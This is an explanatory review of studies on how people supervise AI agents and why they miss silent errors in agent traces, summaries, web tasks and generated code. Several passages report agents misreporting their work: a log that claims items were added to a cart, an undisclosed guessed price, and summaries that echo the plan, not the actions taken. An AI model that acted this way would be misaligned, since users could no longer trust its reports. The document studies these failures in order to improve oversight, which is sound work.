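Two participants noticed the assumption about residency, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching the browser at the right time.

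Ticket prices also varied by day, so the answer depended on which day the agent picked. A ten-dollar difference in the adult price would change the saving by 80 dollars, since two adults would each make four visits. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the agent to use an average price, another the highest price, and the third weekend prices only. No default would have suited all of them, so the agent needed to ask or to say which date it had used.

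When marking answers, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices about residency and dates unless the participant had specified something else. The ten wrong answers were therefore wrong even on the agent's own assumptions, and some of the "correct" ones could still have misled a family that lived in Seattle.

These assumptions would leave different traces. To find the guessed price, a user could look for the point where the agent searched for a figure, failed to find it and supplied its own. The residency assumption is harder to find, because leaving a box unticked adds nothing to a log of actions. The only sign might be an empty box in a screenshot.

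A single line under the final answer could have disclosed all three choices: "Youth price estimated, non-resident rates, prices for one date only." This is the strongest argument for blaming the interface, because the line is short and the agent wouldn't need to get better at finding prices to add it. The system would, however, need to detect that it had made those choices.

### The pizza order and the missing recipes

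In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two new items.

This case also supports the view that the agent's report misleads the user, because the log entry was false. But the correct number was available in the browser, and nothing in the display drew attention to the mismatch. Magentic-UI's log mixes the agent's descriptions of its work with links to screenshots, which are independent evidence of what happened. If the interface had shown the item count from the cart next to the log entry, the participant would probably have seen the problem.

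The recipe task gives this view less support. For most of the wrong lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the website's appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the page. A display of the agent's actions cannot include recipes the agent never looked at. At best, it could warn the user that the agent had stopped before the end of the page.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the display's text, screenshots or plans were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to distinct stages of the work. One said that if he missed something at the time, "it's hard for me to go back".

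Even so, the study cannot show that the layout caused the missed errors, because everyone used the same layout. The participants were also supervising three tasks at once in an unfamiliar system, and the flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to miss failures when they have other work to do. The participants might have missed the guessed price even in a clearer display.

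### Three shorter displays

If long traces are the problem, shorter ones should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in a second study with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. Participants imagined that they were coming back to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers summarised the traces in three ways:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
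- The citation display was a short written explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification display was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

All three displays came with highlighted screenshots, and participants could still open the full Magentic-UI trace. They judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

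| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer | Times people consulted the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 min 7 s | 4 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 min 54 s | 2 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 min 2 s | 8 |

These catch rates measure only detection, since participants didn't have to repair the answers. The rates may also be slightly too high, because on some tasks the researchers counted "insufficient information to confirm" as a correct response. Some participants may therefore have been credited with a catch when they doubted an answer but had no idea what was wrong with it.

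When people accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant called the process "quite reasonable", and another wrote that the steps "seem logical". Both could have been right about the process. Visiting the aquarium's website, looking up the prices and multiplying by four is a sensible way to work out the cost of four visits, but the answer can still be wrong if the agent makes up one of the prices. The flowchart drew the most attention to the process, and people using it caught the fewest errors.

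Some participants trusted an answer because the display showed evidence for it. When more than one screenshot supported the same point, several participants did not open them all, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

The comparison between the displays is weak. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification display may have had errors that were easier to spot. Its lead over the flowchart was only six judgements. The researchers also made the summaries and highlights by hand, whereas a commercial product would have to generate them automatically. They marked a requirement as met when the agent's trace wrongly recorded it as met, so the checklist could show a tick beside a requirement the agent had failed to meet.

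The specification display's better result may also have little to do with its brevity. People spent the most time with this display and, while using it, most often consulted the full trace it was meant to replace. One participant found its context "very torn apart" and mostly checked the whole run instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may have made people think harder. If so, the display worked partly because it sent people back to the full trace.

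The study did not measure how many errors people would have caught with the ordinary Magentic-UI display alone. Participants ranked the four displays by how much they liked them, and Magentic-UI came last on average. But the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first because of its detail.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) provides some cleaner evidence that layout matters. In that study, 20 people located errors in coding agents' traces more accurately with a redesigned display than with the original. However, a third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy from their own redesign.

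### Supervising through a split screen

Everyone in the second study arrived after the agent had finished. Watching it live might be safer, since the user sees each page as the agent acts on it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with web pages that contained dark patterns. These are designs that steer people into something they might not otherwise choose, such as a consent box that is already ticked or an extra item slipped into a cart. An agent that leaves the box ticked has made a choice for the user, who may never find out.

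The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator on a split screen, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its browser in the other. The participants watched recordings of Operator, to avoid long waits and keep the agent's behaviour constant. They could pause the recording, approve an action by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping ahead.

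Supervising the agent narrowed people's attention to the path it took. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and overlooked the manipulation around other products. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided he would have picked something else. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone.

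The split screen caused some of the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the browser changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the panels showed its actions but not its reasons. Interpreting the agent took effort away from examining the page.

But people did better overall when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the avoidance rates they list improved in only ten, stayed at 100% in four, and fell in two. The largest gain was on preselected options, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided when supervising. The larger decline was on websites that forced people to register, where avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

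Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. A supervisor can therefore prevent harm without understanding the error, as long as something looks odd. Supervisors are unlikely to catch a guessed ticket price this way, because it looks normal.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, avoidance rates with a supervisor ranged from 25% to 82%. Comparing supervisors with people working alone cannot separate the benefit of human oversight from that of a cautious agent.

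It is also unclear how much of the narrowing the split screen caused, because the study did not compare it with another display. People may focus on an agent's choice simply because they have delegated the choosing. The recordings could have added to the narrowing, because they showed only the parts of each page that Operator had visited, while a live browser would have let people scroll. The difference in reported awareness was only seven percentage points.

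### Too much detail or too little

Improving these displays involves a trade-off, because a full trace contains the step that went wrong but is too long for most people to read, and a shorter summary may omit that step.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much coding agents' final reports leave out by comparing them with logs of what the agents did. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues also used. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command.

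A report can reasonably leave out most of an agent's actions, since nobody needs to hear about every file it opened. But a short report looks much the same whether or not it has left out something important. Reports from sessions in which the developer later changed or removed the agent's code omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than other reports did, so a reader could not treat a sparse report as a warning.

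Summaries may be least informative when the agent does something unplanned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. Their method compares the order of broad types of action, so it does not show that the summaries were wrong about the outcome. But such a summary would look familiar to a user who had approved the plan, and so would reassure them.

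In the aquarium task, a summary might read "looked up ticket prices and calculated the saving", which is short and almost entirely true but omits the guess. The full trace would include the guess, but the user would have to find it among the searches and page loads. Folding the actions under a heading, as Magentic-UI does, keeps both versions available, but the user still has to suspect that something is wrong under the heading that contains the guess.

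Links and screenshots are also shorter than a full trace, but they lose information in other ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. A link to the apartment website may open without the location, student filter or price order the agent used, so the user has to repeat the search to check the answer. A screenshot can show those settings, but the user cannot scroll down to see whether the agent missed a cheaper apartment.

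Logs can be hard to use because of their order as well as their length. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, points out that a chronological log suits someone who wants to replay the run from the beginning, but that someone comparing two findings may have to jump between distant entries and remember the details of each. Participants made their own tables and diagrams to answer questions that were hard to answer from the log.

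The obvious compromise is to show only the steps that matter, which would be about three in twelve for the web tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined. Selecting those steps is fairly easy if the agent has written that it could not find a price and would use an estimate, because software can search for such a statement. It is much harder if the agent made a choice without identifying it as one, as may have happened with the residency box.

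The specification display dealt with this by listing assumptions separately from actions. Half of the participants praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. But the researchers wrote the lists by hand, already knowing which answers were wrong.

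## The view that users check for the wrong thing

On this view, people often check an agent's work but choose checks that could not have revealed the error. For example, if the sales manager only counts the rows in her database, she will not find the swapped addresses.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without examining it closely. Several had judged the work by whatever was easiest to see. One had asked an agent to build something, tried a few of its functions and carried on without reading the code. Another checked what the agent was doing only when something did not work. A third said that even a long conversation with an agent can take very little thought, because the user may only be typing "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Some had decided the task did not deserve more effort, while others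 realised only later that they had barely looked.

Recollections like these cannot show what a better check would have found, so the researchers ran an experiment in which they knew where every error was.

### An experiment with planted defects

All 36 participants could program in Python. Most rated themselves as intermediate, six as beginners and seven as advanced. Each completed six short tasks that resembled parts of a gym's booking system, such as adding up members' charges or building a waiting list. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put it straight into the file.

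Participants had what they needed to test the result. They could reopen a brief that listed all the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and ask the agent questions. They also had automatic tests, which the code had to pass before they could submit the task. They could not see the tests' contents, but the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

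The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was right. Of the six tasks, two had correct code, two had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests, and two had a visible failure that made the tests fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem. Participants got one of each kind in the first three tasks, saw how their solutions had scored, and then got one of each again in the same order.

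Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, a catch rate of 39%. This rate excludes defects that they found but did not repair. One other silent-defect task had no usable result.

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges two classes when one ends exactly as the next begins | Two back-to-back classes in one room | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
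| Attendance | Drops a member from the second class they attend | One member checked in to two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps the first reading listed for a machine instead of the latest | Two readings for one machine, with the latest not listed first | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
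| Class tags | Lets duplicates back in if their capital letters differ | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and a refund for the same member | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Each percentage is rough because it comes from about a dozen attempts. But the percentages vary so widely that the 39% average must depend heavily on which six defects the researchers planted.

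### Which tests expose the missing refunds

The billing task shows why some checks were useless. The function had to work out how much each member owed. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges make no difference. The agent's code treated refunds as if they were cancellations. If *A* is the sum of a member's approved charges and *R* is the sum of their refunds, then:

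correct total = *A* − *R*

agent's total = *A*

The two totals differ by *R*, so they match in any test without a refund. The dollar amounts in the table are made up.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Approved charges of 50 and 30 | 80 | 80 | No |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 | No |
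| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 20 | 30 | 50 | Yes, if the user works out the right answer |

The test with a cancelled charge is sensible. Someone who ran it would have read the brief, picked out a rule the agent might have got wrong, and confirmed that the agent had got it right. They would still have missed the defect, and might have trusted the code more than before.

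The full refund is the best test because the user knows in advance that the answer should be zero. A partial refund in a longer list of charges also produces a wrong total, but the user has to do the arithmetic to notice. Rerunning the example in the brief, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not reveal the error.

Billing was probably the easiest defect to catch because most people know what a refund should do to a bill. The class-times defect is much less obvious. The agent's code correctly merged overlapping classes and separated classes with a gap between them. It went wrong only when one class ended at the exact minute the next one started, and even then the output, a single block from nine to eleven, looks reasonable. Participants spent an average of 8.67 minutes on this task, compared with 6.14 on billing, but only one of the 12 resolved the defect.

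### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs and edits to trace how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Why others stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the required tests alone |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example |
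| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a plausible problem that was not there |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence but did not see what it meant |
| Repaired the defect | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

In the two remaining attempts, participants repaired the defect without a targeted test, in at least one case by reading the code, for a total of 28 repairs. Counting the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix as catches would raise the rate from 39% to 45%.

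These figures are the strongest evidence for the view. The participant made no extra check in only six of the 43 unsuccessful attempts. In 28 of them (65%), the participant did check, but none of the checks could have exposed the defect. Participants were much better at interpreting the evidence once they had it, recognising the defect in 30 of 35 cases.

Interviews after the experiment give some idea of how people chose. One participant ran the tests and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", although the researchers had warned everyone that the tests were incomplete. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases (unusual inputs that a program must still handle). A third had the agent write tests and then ran them. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example for the class tags did not vary in capitalization, tried one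 that did, and saw the code fail.

The display is also hard to blame for these misses. The agent's one short function was on the screen, and participants could open the list of requirements at any time. Users of Magentic-UI, by contrast, had to search a long trace to find the guessed aquarium price. Still, a bare "passed" is arguably a poor display. If the interface had printed "refunds not tested" beside it, more people might have tried a refund.

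The stages depend on some judgement. Two researchers independently coded the same sample of participants' messages and test code and agreed on 75% of it, which is reasonable but leaves room for error in telling a general check from a relevant one. Logs also record little of silent reading, so a participant who studied the code carefully and still missed the defect could be counted as having barely checked.

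A larger share of participants probably made an extra check than would in ordinary work, because they were wearing smart glasses that tracked their eyes, had nothing else to do, and had heard that the tests were incomplete. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed practitioners' own accounts of vibe coding, which means getting an AI to write software and accepting the result with little or no reading. Skipping quality checks was the most common practice, at 36%, and some people considered code good enough if it ran without errors. Another 18% of the practices consisted of trusting the code without checking it. For these users, failing to test is a bigger problem than choosing the wrong test.

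### Better results in the second round

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round (about 91%, compared with 92% in the first), but they recognised the defect in 19 attempts, up from 11. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people targeted their checks better and interpreted them better.

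The evidence for better interpretation is stronger than the evidence for better targeting. After the researchers accounted for differences between tasks, the increases in recognition and repair were statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not.

Participants may have done better because they saw their scores between rounds, which gave them a reason to expect hidden defects. One who had failed a task in the first round said it made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Outside a laboratory, people are seldom told which errors they missed.

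### Skill, time and confidence

Beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. There were few people at either end of the scale, but the trend makes sense, because someone who has written a lot of code knows better which inputs tend to break it. People who often gave AI agents multi-step tasks were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. One possible reason is that users learn nothing from a silent error unless they find out about it.

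Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have found the defect. The class-times task also shows that spending time is not enough if the user never tries an input that exposes the defect.

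Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in successful attempts and 43% in unsuccessful ones. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, though they could have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

Confidence was almost useless as a guide. Among the 43 attempts in which the defect survived, participants gave their confidence that the solution met all the requirements as 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect:

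| Round | Mean confidence, defect resolved | Mean confidence, defect not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Second | 4.22 | 3.94 |

After participants saw the first-round scores, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of them had just learned that they had handed in faulty code.

People were somewhat better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen participants who resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. A user might therefore learn more by asking "did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than by asking "am I sure?" But participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding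 a defect could itself have made them feel they had been thorough.

### After a visible failure

Several participants said that a visible failure had made them more suspicious of the agent. To see whether this helped, Dissanayake and colleagues looked at silent defects that came later in the same round as a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 when the silent defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success undoes the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 attempts came from only six people.

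The paper's other figures make this explanation less convincing. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure makes people more careful for a short time, their performance should then return to about that level, or roughly four out of 11, but they resolved only one. A brief increase in care cannot explain why they did worse than people who had not yet seen a failure in that round, though harder tasks or chance could. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

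The counts are also slightly inconsistent. Together, 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 make 13 of 35, or 37%, but the paper reports 40%, which would be 14, for what should be the same 35 attempts. One attempt barely changes the overall rate, but a second success in the group of 11 would double that group's rate from 9% to 18%.

The design also blurs the comparison between "before" and "after". Every participant saw a visible failure in the first round, so a silent defect that came "before" the second-round failure still came after the first-round one. For some participants, it was the next task after that first failure.

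The before-and-after rates of 39% and 40% provide no evidence that a visible failure has a lasting effect, but the experiment does not establish whether it has a short-term effect.

### No catch rate for visible failures

The paper also says that participants "readily identified faulty outputs when failures were visible". This is plausible, but the researchers do not report how many visible failures participants resolved, although they had usable results for 71 of them. There is therefore no figure to compare with the 39% for silent defects.

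The figure would be hard to interpret in any case, because participants had to pass the automatic tests before they could hand in a task. This meant they could finish with a silent defect but not with a visible failure. A very high catch rate for visible failures would therefore reflect the rules of the experiment more than people's attention. Visible failures were also not always quick to fix. One participant had ten exchanges with the agent and tried the tests six times on a task that has no recorded result.

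The visible defects were also cruder than the silent ones. In billing, for example, the visible defect made the function return an empty result even when there were valid charges, so a participant who ran it once on almost any input would have seen the problem without a failed test. The silent version gave the right total for every member who had not had a refund.

A fairer comparison would plant the same refund defect for everyone and include a refund in the automatic tests for half of the participants. It would also let people hand in work that had failed, as they can in most real settings. The difference in catch rates would show how much the warning helped. The experiment as run is good evidence that people miss many such silent defects, but it cannot show how many more they would catch if the defects were visible.

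### Passing tests taken as proof

Some of the 17 working developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also treated a passing test suite as confirmation that the agent's code was correct. One said that a pass meant the agent "did the job". Another always asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because reading them was easier than going through the code.

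Several interviewees pointed out that this can work if the tests are good. One imagined never reading an agent's code again, provided people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. People would then have to check the tests instead of the code, and somebody would still have to think of including a refund.

The developers used other shortcuts with a similar weakness. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake, especially if the request is ambiguous. Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

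One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and did not test whether anyone's shortcuts let errors through, so they show what developers trust but not how often that trust is misplaced.

Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code, and the tests usually arrive with the code. An agent that has misunderstood a rule can then repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests. In the billing task, it might write a test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, and give the expected total as 50. The code would pass, and a developer skimming the results would see a passing test labelled "refund" and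 have less reason to try a refund than if there were no test.

To catch that, the developer would have to read the test and notice that the expected total is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this with assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it is not. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right.

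Participants accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who would do well. This differs from the result for Python skill in the billing experiment, perhaps because participants there could run the code and skilled programmers knew what to try.

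The hardest assertion to reject was about a function that lists the items two lists have in common. Only 10% of participants noticed that it was wrong. The assertion fails if the first list contains a shared item twice, but neither example supplied with the function has a repeated item in the first list, so anyone who tried the assertion on those examples would have seen it pass.

Written explanations did not help on average. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than an exact explanation did. The assertions came from older models, and each covered only one small function, so the percentages may not apply to the tests that current agents write. The study's more useful finding is that readers felt equally sure whether they were right or wrong.

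### Why an uninformative check is persuasive

In a well-known psychology experiment, people try to discover a rule for three-number sequences, starting from an example such as 2, 4, 6. Many guess that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and test it with sequences such as 8, 10, 12. The experimenter confirms that each one fits, so they become convinced. But the rule is just "increasing numbers", and testing 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, which means testing cases that should fit if the idea is right.

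*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews later research showing that the strategy is not irrational in itself. Whether it misleads people depends on the situation. In the billing task, for example, a user who expects the code to work will naturally enter a few ordinary charges and check the total. This test would immediately reveal a function that returned nothing, as in the visible failure. It would miss only a defect that doesn't affect ordinary charges.

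Such defects may make up a growing share of the errors users see. Coding agents commonly run tests before they report back and can fix the errors those tests expose, so the remaining errors are more likely to be ones that ordinary tests miss. A user who then tries a few ordinary inputs is repeating checks the agent has already done.

A passing test can mislead users because it looks the same on the screen whether or not it could have exposed a defect. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the billing code mishandles refunds. A test without a refund will pass either way, so the chance is still 20% afterward, and ten more tests of ordinary charges wouldn't change it. If the user instead ran a test with a 50% chance of exposing the defect if it exists, a pass would lower the figure to about 11%.

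Calling any of these the wrong check involves some hindsight. The researchers knew that the refunds were missing, while participants had a whole list of requirements to check. The five people who tested for a plausible but absent problem made a reasonable choice and were unlucky. A more practical standard would be to try at least one input for every requirement in the brief. That would have exposed the billing defect, but it might not have exposed the class-times defect unless the user also thought of back-to-back classes. It offers little protection against an unstated assumption, since the brief would have no requirement to test.

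### Checking against the original material

Some users choose better checks because their work gives them something independent to compare the result with. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue as each used Claude Science, Anthropic's agent, to analyse their own data. A common step is having software draw the boundary of every cell in a microscope image. A biologist can lay those boundaries over the image to see whether they follow the cells. The image existed before the agent started work, so it does not contain the agent's mistakes.

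All ten scientists checked the agent's work against images. Asked whether a full explanation and the code would be enough for them to trust a result they could not see, all ten chose one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale. They also used information that the agent had no obvious way to access. One scientist agreed with the agent's warnings about part of an image because they remembered that the laboratory had run out of the antibody needed for it.

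Even good evidence can be incomplete. When the agent showed one scientist an image with a single marker, a signal that helps identify cell types, the scientist said they would also have to look at other markers but seemed satisfied with the image for the time being. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the analyses were biologically correct, so nobody knows how many errors these checks caught.

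Getting the right evidence could also take a long time. The agent mostly produced fixed plots, but the scientists wanted to move around the image and zoom in. Four of them opened the data in a separate viewer. One of these had first tried to get the agent to set up an interactive view, and had a working one 24 minutes after the first attempt failed.

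## The view that light checking is often sensible

On this view, users miss some silent errors because finding every one would be more trouble than the errors themselves. The sales manager could compare all 40 records with the spreadsheet field by field, but that could take about as much work as copying them herself. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had decided that a task wasn't worth a closer look.

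In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst spends 28 fewer minutes than the first but leaves two errors in the brief. That is a bad trade-off if the brief goes to a company's board, but it may be a good one if the brief is background reading for an informal chat.

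### When a check pays for itself

A check pays when:

error rate × chance the check catches the error × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

The loss here is how much worse it is to deal with the error later than now. If the repair takes ten minutes either way, those ten minutes aren't part of the loss.

Suppose an agent produces 100 results that look finished, and 10 of them are wrong. A check takes 5 minutes and catches 40% of errors, and each missed error wastes 300 minutes. These numbers are invented, although 40% is close to the 39% catch rate in the booking-system experiment. Checking all 100 results would take 500 minutes and catch 4 of the 10 errors, saving 1,200 minutes, or an average of 12 minutes per check.

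Changing one or two of the numbers can reverse the answer. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Case | Error rate | Chance of catching the error | Loss | Value of the check | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 40% | 300 min | 12 min | 5 min | Yes |
| Errors are easy to undo | 10% | 40% | 30 min | 1.2 min | 5 min | No |
| The agent is more reliable | 1% | 40% | 300 min | 1.2 min | 5 min | No |
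| The check is slower but better | 10% | 80% | 300 min | 24 min | 15 min | Yes |
| The check cannot expose the error | 10% | 0% | 300 min | 0 min | 5 min | No |

This view rests mainly on the second and third cases, where a user who skips the checks is making a good decision even though some errors will get through. In the last case, the manager would have done better to save her five minutes, because counting rows can't reveal that the addresses are swapped.

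More checking is not always better. A check that caught 90% of errors but took 40 minutes would save 27 minutes, so it would lose time. In research on automation, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) similarly notes that extensive cross-checking does not always help, and that the right amount depends on the work.

Some kinds of work take much less time to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents with making judgements. Confirming that an agent copied a date correctly takes far less time than finding the date, so the tool saves time even if someone reviews everything. Checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it, so a full review leaves little or no saving.

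*Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that checking an answer is slower and more expensive for people with unreliable connections, costly mobile data or no access to paywalled journals.

### Errors that a careful user still lets through

Lijo turns this reasoning into a model that also covers how long to check, treating checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the user finds it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time to find an error. The first few minutes are the most productive, because the longer a user looks without finding an error, the less likely the draft is to contain one.

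Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *R* the cost of repairing an error now, and *c* the cost of missing it. If the user knows *q*, the checking time that minimises the total cost is:

*V* = *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

When *q* is below *q*†, checking takes more time than it saves on average. In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. This makes *q*† about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the user should check each one for about 12 minutes and then stop, even though about 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error.

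This is the best argument that delegating work means accepting some missed errors. The user in the example knows the error rate, checks well and cares about the outcome, but still lets some errors through because catching them would take more time than they waste.

Under this model, if the agent improves so that only 2% of drafts are wrong, the user should check for about 4 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

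However, the formula assumes that the longer a user checks, the more likely they are to find the error. Someone testing the billing code from the booking-system experiment could enter ordinary charges for an hour without discovering that it ignored refunds. Spending more time on the same tests would not catch this kind of error.

### Whether people weigh costs and stakes

If light checking is a reasonable choice, people should check more when an error matters more or is easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 731 people across five studies. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit.

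In one study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents each. They accepted the AI's wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher. In another study, the display showed the AI's path and turned it blue from the point where it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

These results are good evidence that people often choose how much to check. But the participants knew what a right answer was worth and could check an answer by tracing the path. Someone who delegates a week of bookkeeping may not know how serious an error would be or how to find it.

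Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also seem to check selectively. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page, summarizing Anthropic's own research, reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that most of the agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, and that experienced users stepped in when something seemed unusual. This approach is sensible for visible errors but gives little protection against errors that show no obvious signs.

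### When somebody else pays for the error

Under this rule, a check can be worthwhile for everyone affected as a group but not for the user who does it. Suppose that the user loses only 30 minutes to a missed error in the first example, and colleagues or customers lose the other 270. A five-minute check then saves the user 1.2 minutes on average and saves 12 minutes overall, so a user who considers only her own time will skip it.

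*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker and an employer. The worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result, but the employer loses more if the result is wrong. In the model, workers who are poor at spotting errors may stop checking altogether, leaving the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. This can happen even when workers judge the AI's reliability correctly, and the problem gets worse if they overrate it. A more capable AI can also make matters worse, because weak checkers may start delegating work they used to do themselves.

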